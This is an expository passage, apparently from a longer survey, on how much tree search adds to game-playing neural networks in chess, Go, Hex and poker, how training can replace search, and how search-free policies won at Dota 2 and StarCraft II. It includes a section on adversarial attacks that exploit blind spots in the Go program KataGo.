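The quality of play is harder to judge from the table. Puzzles usually have only one good move, which makes agreement with Stockfish more likely than in an ordinary position. Starting positions have at most 20 legal moves, so a random move would rank in the top ten at least half the time. The network fails most clearly on the boards full of knights, where White often has dozens of legal moves and choosing at random might come close to the network's 13.8%.

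Whole games give a better measure. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 100 games against each of Stockfish's five lowest skill levels. It finished 115 Elo points above level 2 in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, a drop of about 240 points. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network was still weaker after the opening had begun to take shape.

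The drop in performance was much smaller against opponents on Lichess. The network's rating was 1550 in standard chess, better than 48.5% of players, and 1571 in Chess960, better than 42.9%. The researchers suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so they get weaker in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If that is right, playing opponents who share its limitation can make a searchless network look more adaptable than it is.

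In Horde, which differs further from standard chess, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network still made legal moves about 96% of the time, but it finished last, behind five weakened versions of a Stockfish engine adapted to such variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, even though it had never been trained to win by capturing every enemy pawn.

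This network is much weaker than DeepMind's or Leela's, and it uses the imitation policy, which did worst in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison. Stronger networks may therefore have losses of a different size. But DeepMind's small action-value network also lost about 500 rating points in Chess960, so the problem isn't limited to imitation.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Training on a narrow choice of positions can weaken a strong chess network. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of BT4 on puzzle solutions, its score on the hardest puzzles, rated 2400 or above, rose from 60.0% to 68.0%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original BT4, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

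Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall to training the network on a fixed set of outside positions instead of ones from its own games. Most game positions offer no immediate win, so a player has to improve a piece or meet a slow threat. The retrained network may have learned to play for tactical wins that were not there.

An even more extreme case came from a training run that heavily rewarded BT4 for spreading its probability over all legal moves. The resulting network still solved 83.1% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. A puzzle takes only a few moves, whereas a game may take 40 or more, and one bad move can lose it. A player that blundered in 5% of positions would blunder at least once in about 87% of 40-move games.

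### Whether search repairs the gaps

Search can find a long mate or refute an unsound sacrifice by following the moves until the result is clear. It is less reliable when the network misjudges a whole class of positions, because a program like AlphaZero uses that same network to evaluate the positions it searches. The best evidence for this comes from Go, where researchers have trained programs to find such errors.

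In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play and combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. The researchers estimated that the network alone plays like one of Europe's top 100 players, and that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than any person. They trained an attacker by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

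The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules at that point. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the restricted program, and it exploited a different weakness.

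In Go, a group of connected stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. This cyclic attack won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 visits per move. In 50-game tests, KataGo still lost 82% of games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the difference between the last two figures could be chance, but the attack clearly worked against far more search than KataGo normally uses.

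The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. An expert player on the team learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would almost certainly beat anyone.

During most of the games it lost, KataGo's network estimated its winning probability at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This helps explain why search did so little. Averaging over many positions can cancel errors that differ between positions, but nearly every position in the tree had the same error. The values change only when the search reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate them correctly.

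KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the error in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the team's later work. Ring-shaped groups rarely arise in self-play, so KataGo has little data about them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well. There are so many possible variations that each new attacker can settle on a different one.

### Attempts at a defence

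From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that by May 2023 the network trained this way, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker. But the attacker recovered after Wang and colleagues continued training it against the new networks.

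In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. One defence was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness. New attackers beat all of these defences.

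| Network under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
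| After nine rounds of defence | cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for the May 2023 network are from Wang and colleagues, and the others are from Tseng and colleagues. The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. But whenever the same attacker played the same network at two levels of search, it won less often against the higher level. More search cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, yet another attacker won 42% of its games against the same network at 65,536 visits, so search can defeat one attack and still leave the program vulnerable to others.

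In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from recapturing. Wu found that the network's predictions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule, although the rule is part of its input. The rule almost never affects the result in normal games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. He describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search corrects it more easily than the error in the cyclic attack.

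These attacks test the worst case. Players used KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic weakness, and its high rating accurately reflected its strength against ordinary opponents. Searchless chess networks could have comparable blind spots that their ratings don't reflect. Ruoss and colleagues varied their network's first five moves on Lichess to stop opponents from repeating a winning game, but acknowledge that a persistent opponent might still find weaknesses.

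KataGo has since adopted transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and the main training run received its first transformer networks on August 25. The site describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer failed against such attacks, so the new design may still have the weakness.

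## How much search adds and how much training can replace

The simplest way to measure what search adds is to run the same network with and without it. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero's network was rated 1777 when it played the top move from its policy output, and 2470 when it guided 400 MCTS simulations per move. Leela's T82 network was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it. By the Elo formula, that 566-point gap gives the version with search an expected score of about 96% against the version without it.

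How much search adds depends on the comparison. T82's value output reached 2418, so the 400 simulations added only 440 points. Against bots on Lichess, T82's policy was rated 2224 and the searching version 2620, a gap of 396 points. On puzzles, search cut T82's failure rate from 11.4% to 0.4%.

Part of the benefit of search comes from deciding where to look. Ruoss and colleagues tested Stockfish with two time limits: 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time is about the same, but under the second limit Stockfish can spend most of it on the promising moves. It was rated 2935 under that limit and 2711 under the first.

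A better network without search can play almost as well as a weaker one with it. T82's value output, used without a search tree, is rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations and would score about 43% against it. But T82 and AlphaZero differ in size, design and training data, so their ratings don't show how much training it took to replace the search.

The gap is much larger in Go. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds per move, and its raw network at 3,055. By the formula, the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games. No one could check that figure directly, and the ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength. Five seconds probably allowed around 10,000 simulations, since 1,600 took about 0.4 seconds with a network half as deep in an earlier training run. Better training had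 nearly replaced the search used by the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors in this tournament. The raw network rated only 89 points below it.

### Diminishing returns from search

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested one network at five levels of search. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learned from self-play in two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Renting the machine cost $43.20. The network played against Stockfish 13, which had fixed limits on how many positions it could examine.

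| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches added almost 800 points, while the last 90,000 added 137. The individual gains are uncertain because each rating is based on 100 games against one opponent. At 100 searches, for example, games against a second opponent gave a rating of 2328 instead of 2456. Braun's program followed 4 lines at once at 10,000 searches and 16 at once at 100,000. This saves time, but the program has to choose some lines before it knows the results of others, so the last two gains may understate the value of search.

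Braun also trained a much smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2873, slightly below the large network's 2925 with 1,000 searches, though the margins of error overlap. The small network thus needed about 100 times as many searches for similar strength, and about seven times as much computation per move if the computation in a forward pass is proportional to the number of parameters. The computation estimate is rough because Braun found that parameter counts are a poor guide to speed.

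### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex suits this kind of experiment because it has simple rules, works on small boards and never ends in a draw.

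Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method and had them play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A tree with one node contains only the current position, so the program plays from a single forward pass. Ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much in search at the same Elo rating, and this held down to a single node.

Suppose that a network needs a search of 225 nodes to reach a certain rating. Since 225 is 15 × 15, replacing the search takes two tenfold increases in training, or 100 times the original amount. More generally, replacing a search of s nodes multiplies the training by

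s^(log 10 / log 15), or about s^0.85.

For Jones's largest trees, with 512 nodes, that is a factor of about 200.

Training takes far more computation than search in absolute terms, although the two trade off almost evenly in proportional terms. A forward pass in these networks takes about 500,000 arithmetic operations, so a search of 225 nodes takes about 10^8. Training for the 9×9 board took up to about 10^17. Jones attributes the difference to search having to optimize only for the current position, while training must optimize over the entire distribution of positions.

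Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in self-play games of Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the n-th most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n. If that held exactly, the positions ranked 1,001 to 10,000 would together come up about as often as those ranked 10,001 to 100,000. Each further gain of that size in the share of play the network covers would then require it to handle ten times as many positions. Networks generalize, so they don't have to learn every position separately, but this pattern may help explain why equal gains in strength require multiplying the training.

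In Connect Four, the networks' value estimates were most accurate for the most frequent positions and got worse as positions became rarer. Difficulty alone would predict the opposite, because the frequent positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver the longest to evaluate. Search can therefore be especially useful in rare positions, where the network has had the least training and there may be less of the game left to calculate.

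### How the rate changes with strength

Jones's figure is an average over players of different strengths. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) replicated and extended his experiments for the research organization Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. "Inference" in the title means running a trained network, which here includes search. Among weak Hex players, ten times as much training replaced about 40 times as much search, but among strong players, it took about 40 times as much training to replace 13 times as much search.

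The trade-off disappeared near perfect play. On a scale where perfect play is 0, enlarging the network alone was enough to reach about −500 points, but further improvement also required more search. This suggests that even in a small game, a network may need some search to correct its remaining errors.

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated the range over which training and search can be exchanged reasonably efficiently, which they defined as a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. For tree search in Hex, this range covered at most a factor of 40 in training and a factor of 40 in search, so a 225-fold reduction in search goes well beyond it. A 100-fold increase in training is therefore a reasonable estimate from Jones's average rate, but a strong player could need much more.

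### When extra training pays for itself

As with amortization in general, the extra training pays for itself only after enough decisions. Let T be the amount of training for a player that searches s nodes per decision, and c the computation for one forward pass. If k times as much training makes the search unnecessary, the extra training costs (k − 1) · T and saves (s − 1) · c at each decision. The number of decisions needed to break even is therefore

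N = (k − 1) · T / ((s − 1) · c).

For k = 100 and s = 225, N is about 0.44 · T / c. Suppose the searchless player takes 10^17 operations to train, so the searching player takes 10^15, and both networks use 500,000 operations per forward pass. Then N is about 880 million decisions. Each player makes at most 41 moves in a game on a 9×9 board, so the extra training saves compute overall only after more than 20 million games.

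A compromise between training and search often takes less total computation than either extreme. At Jones's rate, a player with 10 times the original training needs to search only 15 nodes. The table gives the total computation for each player, in units of 10^15 operations.

| Player | After 10 million decisions | After 1 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, 225 nodes | 2.1 | 114 | 11,251 |
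| 10 times the training, 15 nodes | 10.1 | 17.5 | 760 |
| 100 times the training, 1 node | 100 | 100.5 | 150 |

The first tenfold increase in training saves as much compute as it uses after about 86 million decisions. The second uses ten times as much compute and saves one fifteenth as much per decision, so it needs about 13 billion decisions to do the same. For totals between 86 million and 13 billion decisions, the player with a small search uses the least compute of the three.

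Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a general rule for finding the cheapest compromise. Suppose that multiplying the training by 10^β allows a developer to divide the total computation for inference by 10^α without losing performance. If a plan spends T on training and I on inference, the plans that perform equally well spend

10^(−βt) · T + 10^(αt) · I

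for different values of t. When the original plan is already the cheapest, this sum has its minimum at t = 0. Setting its derivative there to zero gives β · T = α · I. The share of the total that should go to training is therefore α / (α + β).

With Jones's rate, β is 1 and α is about 1.18, so training should get 54% of the computation. The two shares would stay fairly close to each other even if the rate were somewhat different. Epoch AI uses this result to argue that companies should spend similar amounts on training language models and on running them.

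For Hex, the rule implies that removing search entirely makes sense only when the forward passes over the player's lifetime use about as much computation as its training. With the figures above, that is on the order of 100 billion decisions. This estimate considers only computation, and a system that has to answer within milliseconds may need a searchless network much sooner.

### Search in poker

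Poker allows a similar comparison in a game where players can't see each other's cards. Noam Brown developed poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before he joined OpenAI. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford University, Brown (2026) describes how an annual competition between research groups' poker programs became a contest to build larger models. These programs computed a strategy in advance. No-limit Texas hold'em has too many situations to treat each one separately, so developers grouped similar hands into "buckets" and gave every hand in a bucket the same strategy. More buckets made the strategy more precise but larger.

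Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared larger strategies with search in simplified versions of hold'em. Their program used the precomputed strategy until three or four shared cards were on the table, then solved the rest of the game afresh, so it no longer depended on the buckets. They measured exploitability, the average amount that a perfect opponent would win per hand, in thousandths of the big blind. The big blind is a bet that one player has to make at the start of each hand.

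The table compares strategies without search and with the search method that did best overall. Lower numbers are better.

| Game | Buckets | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small game, search after three shared cards | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small game, search after three shared cards | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large game, search after three shared cards | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large game, search after three shared cards | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
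| Game with search after the fourth shared card | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Game with search after the fourth shared card | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small game, adding search to the 200-bucket strategy helped almost as much as using 150 times as many buckets. In the last game, using a hundred times as many buckets only halved the exploitability, and adding search helped far more. The best results came from combining search with a large strategy. These results don't give an exchange rate comparable with Jones's, because the number of buckets measures a strategy's size and not the computation used to produce it.

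Hidden information also makes search harder to do correctly, because a poker program, unlike a chess program, has to consider moves that its opponent might have made earlier. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which one player sees the result of a coin toss. That player can either sell the coin, which is worth 0.5 on average if it landed heads and −0.5 if tails, or make the other player guess the result. The first player wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. If the second player always guesses heads, the first can sell on heads and make the second guess on tails, for an average of 0.75. How often the second player should guess heads depends on the selling prices, even though the second player guesses only when the first has not sold.

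The simplest poker search ignores this problem by assuming that the opponent has followed the expected strategy so far. An opponent can exploit this assumption by reaching the same point with different hands than that strategy would. The method usually did well in the experiments, but in the large game with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. Search can make play worse if it starts from a wrong assumption about how the situation arose.

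Search was especially valuable against bets that the precomputed strategy didn't cover. Brown and Sandholm left bets of three-quarters of the pot out of one strategy, then let the opponent make them. The program's exploitability was 1,465 when it treated each such bet as one of the sizes the strategy covered, but only 119 when it solved the rest of the game afresh after the bet.

In 2015 the same team's program Claudico lost to professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands. In January 2017 the team's program Libratus, which used the new search methods from the third betting round onwards, beat four leading specialists by 147 thousandths per hand over 120,000 hands. Libratus also computed its initial strategy with a new algorithm, so search was probably not the only reason for the improvement.

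### Beyond small boards

Jones's rate comes from boards no larger than 9×9 and trees of at most 512 nodes, and it may not apply to the far larger searches of strong chess and Go programs. If it did, replacing Braun's search of 100,000 nodes would take about 18,000 times as much training and raise the $43.20 rental to about $770,000. But training the same network for longer would almost certainly not be enough. Braun's later training runs brought diminishing gains, and he expects further training to add perhaps tens of Elo points, compared with the 1,593 that search adds. A larger version of the network regained the earlier strength but did not exceed it, though it trained only briefly.

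Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero players of Checkers and the African board game Oware improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. In these games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks evaluated those late positions better but did worse on the more important early ones. Neumann and Gros propose that the players declined because their networks focused on common positions. All the players used 300 simulations per move, so the experiments do not show whether more search would have compensated.

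Elo estimates of how much search and training can substitute for each other also cover only typical play. Neither ten million visits per move nor further training eliminated KataGo's weakness against cyclic attacks, so neither could dependably replace the other in that case.

Language models provide a rough comparison from outside games, because they can use more computation on an answer by writing out longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach the score that models with ten times as much training reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The factor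 of 14 is close to Jones's 15, but this may be a coincidence. A token usually takes less computation in a smaller model, and the figures are averages over the highest-scoring models in each group, which can differ in many ways besides their amount of training.

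## Search during training as the source of learned intuition

The strongest searchless chess networks do not build a tree of future moves when they play, but search programs produced most of their training data. One could object that these networks only move search from play to training rather than replacing it. The strength of this objection depends on how much search went into their training and whether they could have become as strong without it.

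### The search behind the networks

Ruoss and colleagues trained DeepMind's chess networks by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of another system, in this case Stockfish. Producing the labels took 8,864 days of Stockfish computation, or about 24 years. With the same computation, Stockfish could have played about 13 million 40-move games at the same settings. Even if training and running the network required no computation, distillation would save none until the network had played that many games.

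AlphaZero's training used search even more heavily. Silver and colleagues trained its chess network on 44 million games that the program played against itself, with 800 simulations for every move. At about 80 moves per game, counting both sides, that is roughly 2.8 trillion simulations. A simulation takes about one forward pass, so a player that used only the policy output would need to play some 70 billion games to run the network as many times. They used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and only 64, of a newer type, to adjust the network's weights.

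Leela's networks learn in the same way, from the share of visits that a tree search gives each move and from the results of the games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies puzzles that one of Leela's transformers gets wrong even though the right move appears partway through its forward pass. For these puzzles, the search that the network learned to imitate would have put almost all of its weight on the right move.

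### Expert iteration

AlphaZero had no strong program to learn from. Its network started with random weights, and its teacher was a search that used the network itself. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same idea independently for the game of Hex and called it expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a network that answers in one forward pass. Training repeats four steps:

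1. The program plays against itself to produce positions.
2. In each position, the network guides a tree search, which usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its immediate answer comes closer to the result of the search.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) attributes the improvement in the second step to the search concentrating its visits on the moves with the highest average value. The network's probabilities reflect what earlier searches found in similar positions, while the new search examines the consequences of each move in the current position.

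At the start of training, the network's evaluations are useless, but AlphaZero is programmed with the rules, so it correctly scores any simulation that reaches checkmate. The network presumably first learns to evaluate positions near the end of a game, and later searches can use those evaluations when they start from earlier positions.

For each position, AlphaZero's training records the share of visits π(a) that the search gave each move a, and the eventual result z of the game (+1, 0 or −1). The network outputs its own move probabilities p(a) and a value v. Training then reduces

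loss = (z − v)² − the sum over moves a of π(a) · log p(a) + c · the sum of the squared weights.

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. The third, with a small constant c, discourages large weights to limit overfitting. Suppose 800 simulations gave three moves 560, 200 and 40 visits, or shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the network gave them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The second term is then 1.33, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search. Training therefore shifts probability from the second move, which the network rated highest, to the first, which the search visited most.

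### When the student passes the teacher

In one-off distillation, the teacher never improves. If Stockfish consistently misjudges some type of position, the network gets a lower loss by reproducing the misjudgement. The network may slightly outperform the teacher where the teacher's errors are random, because errors in similar positions partly cancel out. But Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine that labelled the data, and their largest network was about 400 Elo points weaker.

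Anthony and colleagues' work on Hex includes both one-off distillation and the full loop. They first trained a network to imitate a tree search that used no network itself. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random games from them. The network learned from 100,000 of the search's decisions, then from 300,000 more in positions from the network's own games, which added 120 Elo points. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search, so the two were about equally strong.

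Using the network to guide the search broke the tie. The combination won 97% of games against the original search, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The network could then learn from the stronger, guided search, and as the cycle continued, later networks became comfortably stronger than the searches from earlier in training. The strength of the current search still limits what the network can learn from it, but that limit rises with each round.

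The experiments also suggest why DeepMind's imitation policy, which learned only Stockfish's best move, was weak. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the share of visits the search gave each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on avoiding serious mistakes.

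Anthony and colleagues also continued training the same starting network without search, using REINFORCE, which makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less so. In Hex, expert iteration produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations, counting those made during its searches.

### Planning to learn and planning to act

A program can use search in training without using it afterwards, and researchers can measure the two uses separately. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learns a model that predicts the rewards, values and promising actions that matter for planning, and searches using that model instead of given rules.

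During training, search can supply the targets that the network learns to imitate. It can also choose the program's actions, which determine the situations the program learns from. Hamrick and colleagues switched each use on and off in eight tasks, and tested the trained programs with and without search. Programs that did not use search for their targets still looked one step ahead to compute them.

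The table gives rounded scores measured without search after training. On its scale, 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full program, which searches both during and after training. In Acrobot the program has to balance a double pendulum, and in Sokoban it has to push boxes onto targets.

| Task | Search supplies targets | Search chooses training actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (video game) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
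| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Cheetah (running) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 92 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A program that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search afterwards scored a median of 46.7. Using search for both purposes in training added about 44 points, and using it after training added only about 10 more. In six of the eight tasks, the network alone scored at least about 88% as high as the full program.

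The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. Against a Go program of strong amateur level, MuZero won 72% of games with search and 40% without. The scale also makes the difference in Sokoban look small. The full program solved 97% of puzzles and the network alone solved 85%, so without search it failed on five times as many.

Some of these gaps may come from how MuZero chose its actions rather than from missing look-ahead. Without search, it drew actions at random according to the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. This can make a large difference. When Leela's BT4 also drew its moves at random, Miłosz and colleagues found that it gained 361 Elo points if they concentrated its probabilities on the moves it already rated most probable. MuZero with search drew its actions at random too, but according to each action's share of the search's visits, and these shares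 may have been more concentrated than the network's probabilities.

The depth of search during training made little difference in most tasks. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better there. Search after training was a poor substitute for relevant experience. Minipacman programs trained on only a few mazes did somewhat better in a new type of maze when they searched with an exact simulator, but still far worse than programs trained directly on such mazes would.

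Hamrick and colleagues used between 10 and 150 simulations per decision, far fewer than strong game programs use in matches. Their result for Go is consistent with that of AlphaGo Zero, which became much weaker without search, so the finding that search matters mainly in training does not hold for every game.

### Learning without a tree search

Networks can also learn skill from human games. Ruoss and colleagues describe Maia, a project whose networks learned from 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. Maia's developers wanted human-like play rather than maximum strength, so Maia is weak evidence about how strong such a network could become. The original AlphaGo's policy network also learned first from human moves, using 30 million positions. According to Anthony and colleagues, it then improved through REINFORCE, without tree search.

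Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model trained on text. It reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. AlphaZero's policy output, which had learned from trillions of simulations, solved 56.1%. The language model is far weaker than the best chess networks, but its results show that a network can learn to play reasonably well without a search program built to train it.

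Networks that imitate human moves may still learn partly from search, because people calculate variations before they move. Human play also contributed to DeepMind's networks. In Hamrick and colleagues' terms, people chose the training actions and search supplied the targets.

Self-play without a tree search is a more direct test. BT4 gained about 17 points from it, but search had already influenced the experiment. BT4 had learned both its initial move probabilities and the value output that evaluated each new move from games produced using search. A penalty during self-play also kept the network close to those initial probabilities.

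The mistakes that self-play corrected confirm that it relied heavily on BT4's existing move preferences. Where Miłosz and colleagues' training corrected a mistake, BT4's wrong first choice had led the right move by a median of only 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 where the mistake remained. Training never recovered a move that BT4 had ranked sixth or lower, probably because the network hardly ever tried such moves.

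AlphaZero's training deals with this problem by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search. The noise makes the search visit some moves that the network had almost discarded. If one of them turns out well, the search visits it more often, and the network learns to give it a higher probability.

A cleaner test would start from an untrained network. Miłosz and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Ota and colleagues used a related method to train agents from scratch by self-play in five board games, including a reduced form of chess. Success in small games would not show that the method can produce master-strength play in full chess.

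### The origin of a skill and its use

The objection is largely right that the skill came from search during training. DeepMind's and Leela's networks show that a player can reach master strength without searching during the game, but they don't show whether it could have learned to do so without search in training. Agents for some long video games did learn without tree search at any stage.

The objection is weaker as an account of how the trained player chooses its moves. DeepMind's network also plays well in positions that Stockfish never labelled for it, so training on particular search results gave it an ability that generalizes. Its training history cannot establish whether it compares future moves within its forward pass.

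The origin of the skill matters most for tasks where search is hard even during training. AlphaZero had exact rules and could easily play millions of games. MuZero doesn't need the rules, but it still needs a lot of experience with measurable rewards. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has neither an exact simulator nor millions of attempts, so a network for such decisions would have to learn its intuition mainly from records of what people have done.

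## Long games won by policies that do not search

Between 2019 and 2022, three systems reached expert level or better in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II and the board game Stratego, choosing nearly all of their actions from a trained network without searching. Unlike chess players, who see the whole position, players of these games see only part of the situation. They make hundreds or thousands of decisions before anyone wins, and many of those decisions make sense only because of what the player does much later.

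### Rewarding whole sequences of actions

All three systems used policy-gradient training, of which REINFORCE is the simplest form. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise its average result over many games. Let h be what the player has observed so far, π(a | h) the network's probability of taking action a, and R the result of the game. The probability of a whole game is a long product of the network's probabilities for its actions and the game's own probabilities for what happens in between. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the network's terms in the sum depend on its weights. The weights should therefore change in the direction of

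the average over games of R · the sum over steps t of the gradient of log π(a_t | h_t).

The terms for the game have dropped out, so training needs a copy of the game to play but no model that predicts an action's results. The finished network doesn't need such a model either.

This formula gives every action in a won game the same credit, including the blunders. Practical methods therefore replace R with an advantage A, the improvement on what a value network had expected, as in BT4's self-play. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common version, also limits each change. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

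min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing from raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one round.

### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each hero with a copy of the same network. It acted about 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. The network learned by PPO over ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It also received rewards for events such as collecting resources, so it didn't have to learn from the final result alone.

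Rewards count for less the further they lie in the future. A reward k steps away has the weight γ^k, and with steps of T seconds this gives a time horizon of

H = T / (1 − γ).

Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent that had a three-minute horizon, this time with longer horizons. Its win rate kept rising as the horizon lengthened, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, so the training could connect actions with consequences thousands of steps later.

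In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. The game was restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes, and items were bought according to hand-written rules. A second network, trained from scratch on the final version of the game, won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five, so the original had not reached the limit of the method.

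### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army while scouting an opponent they mostly can't see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10^26 possibilities. Their system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players.

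AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a league. Ordinary self-play can cycle, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The league therefore kept old versions as opponents and trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in the main ones. The policy gradient used the result of the game, rewards for following strategies sampled from human play, and a penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

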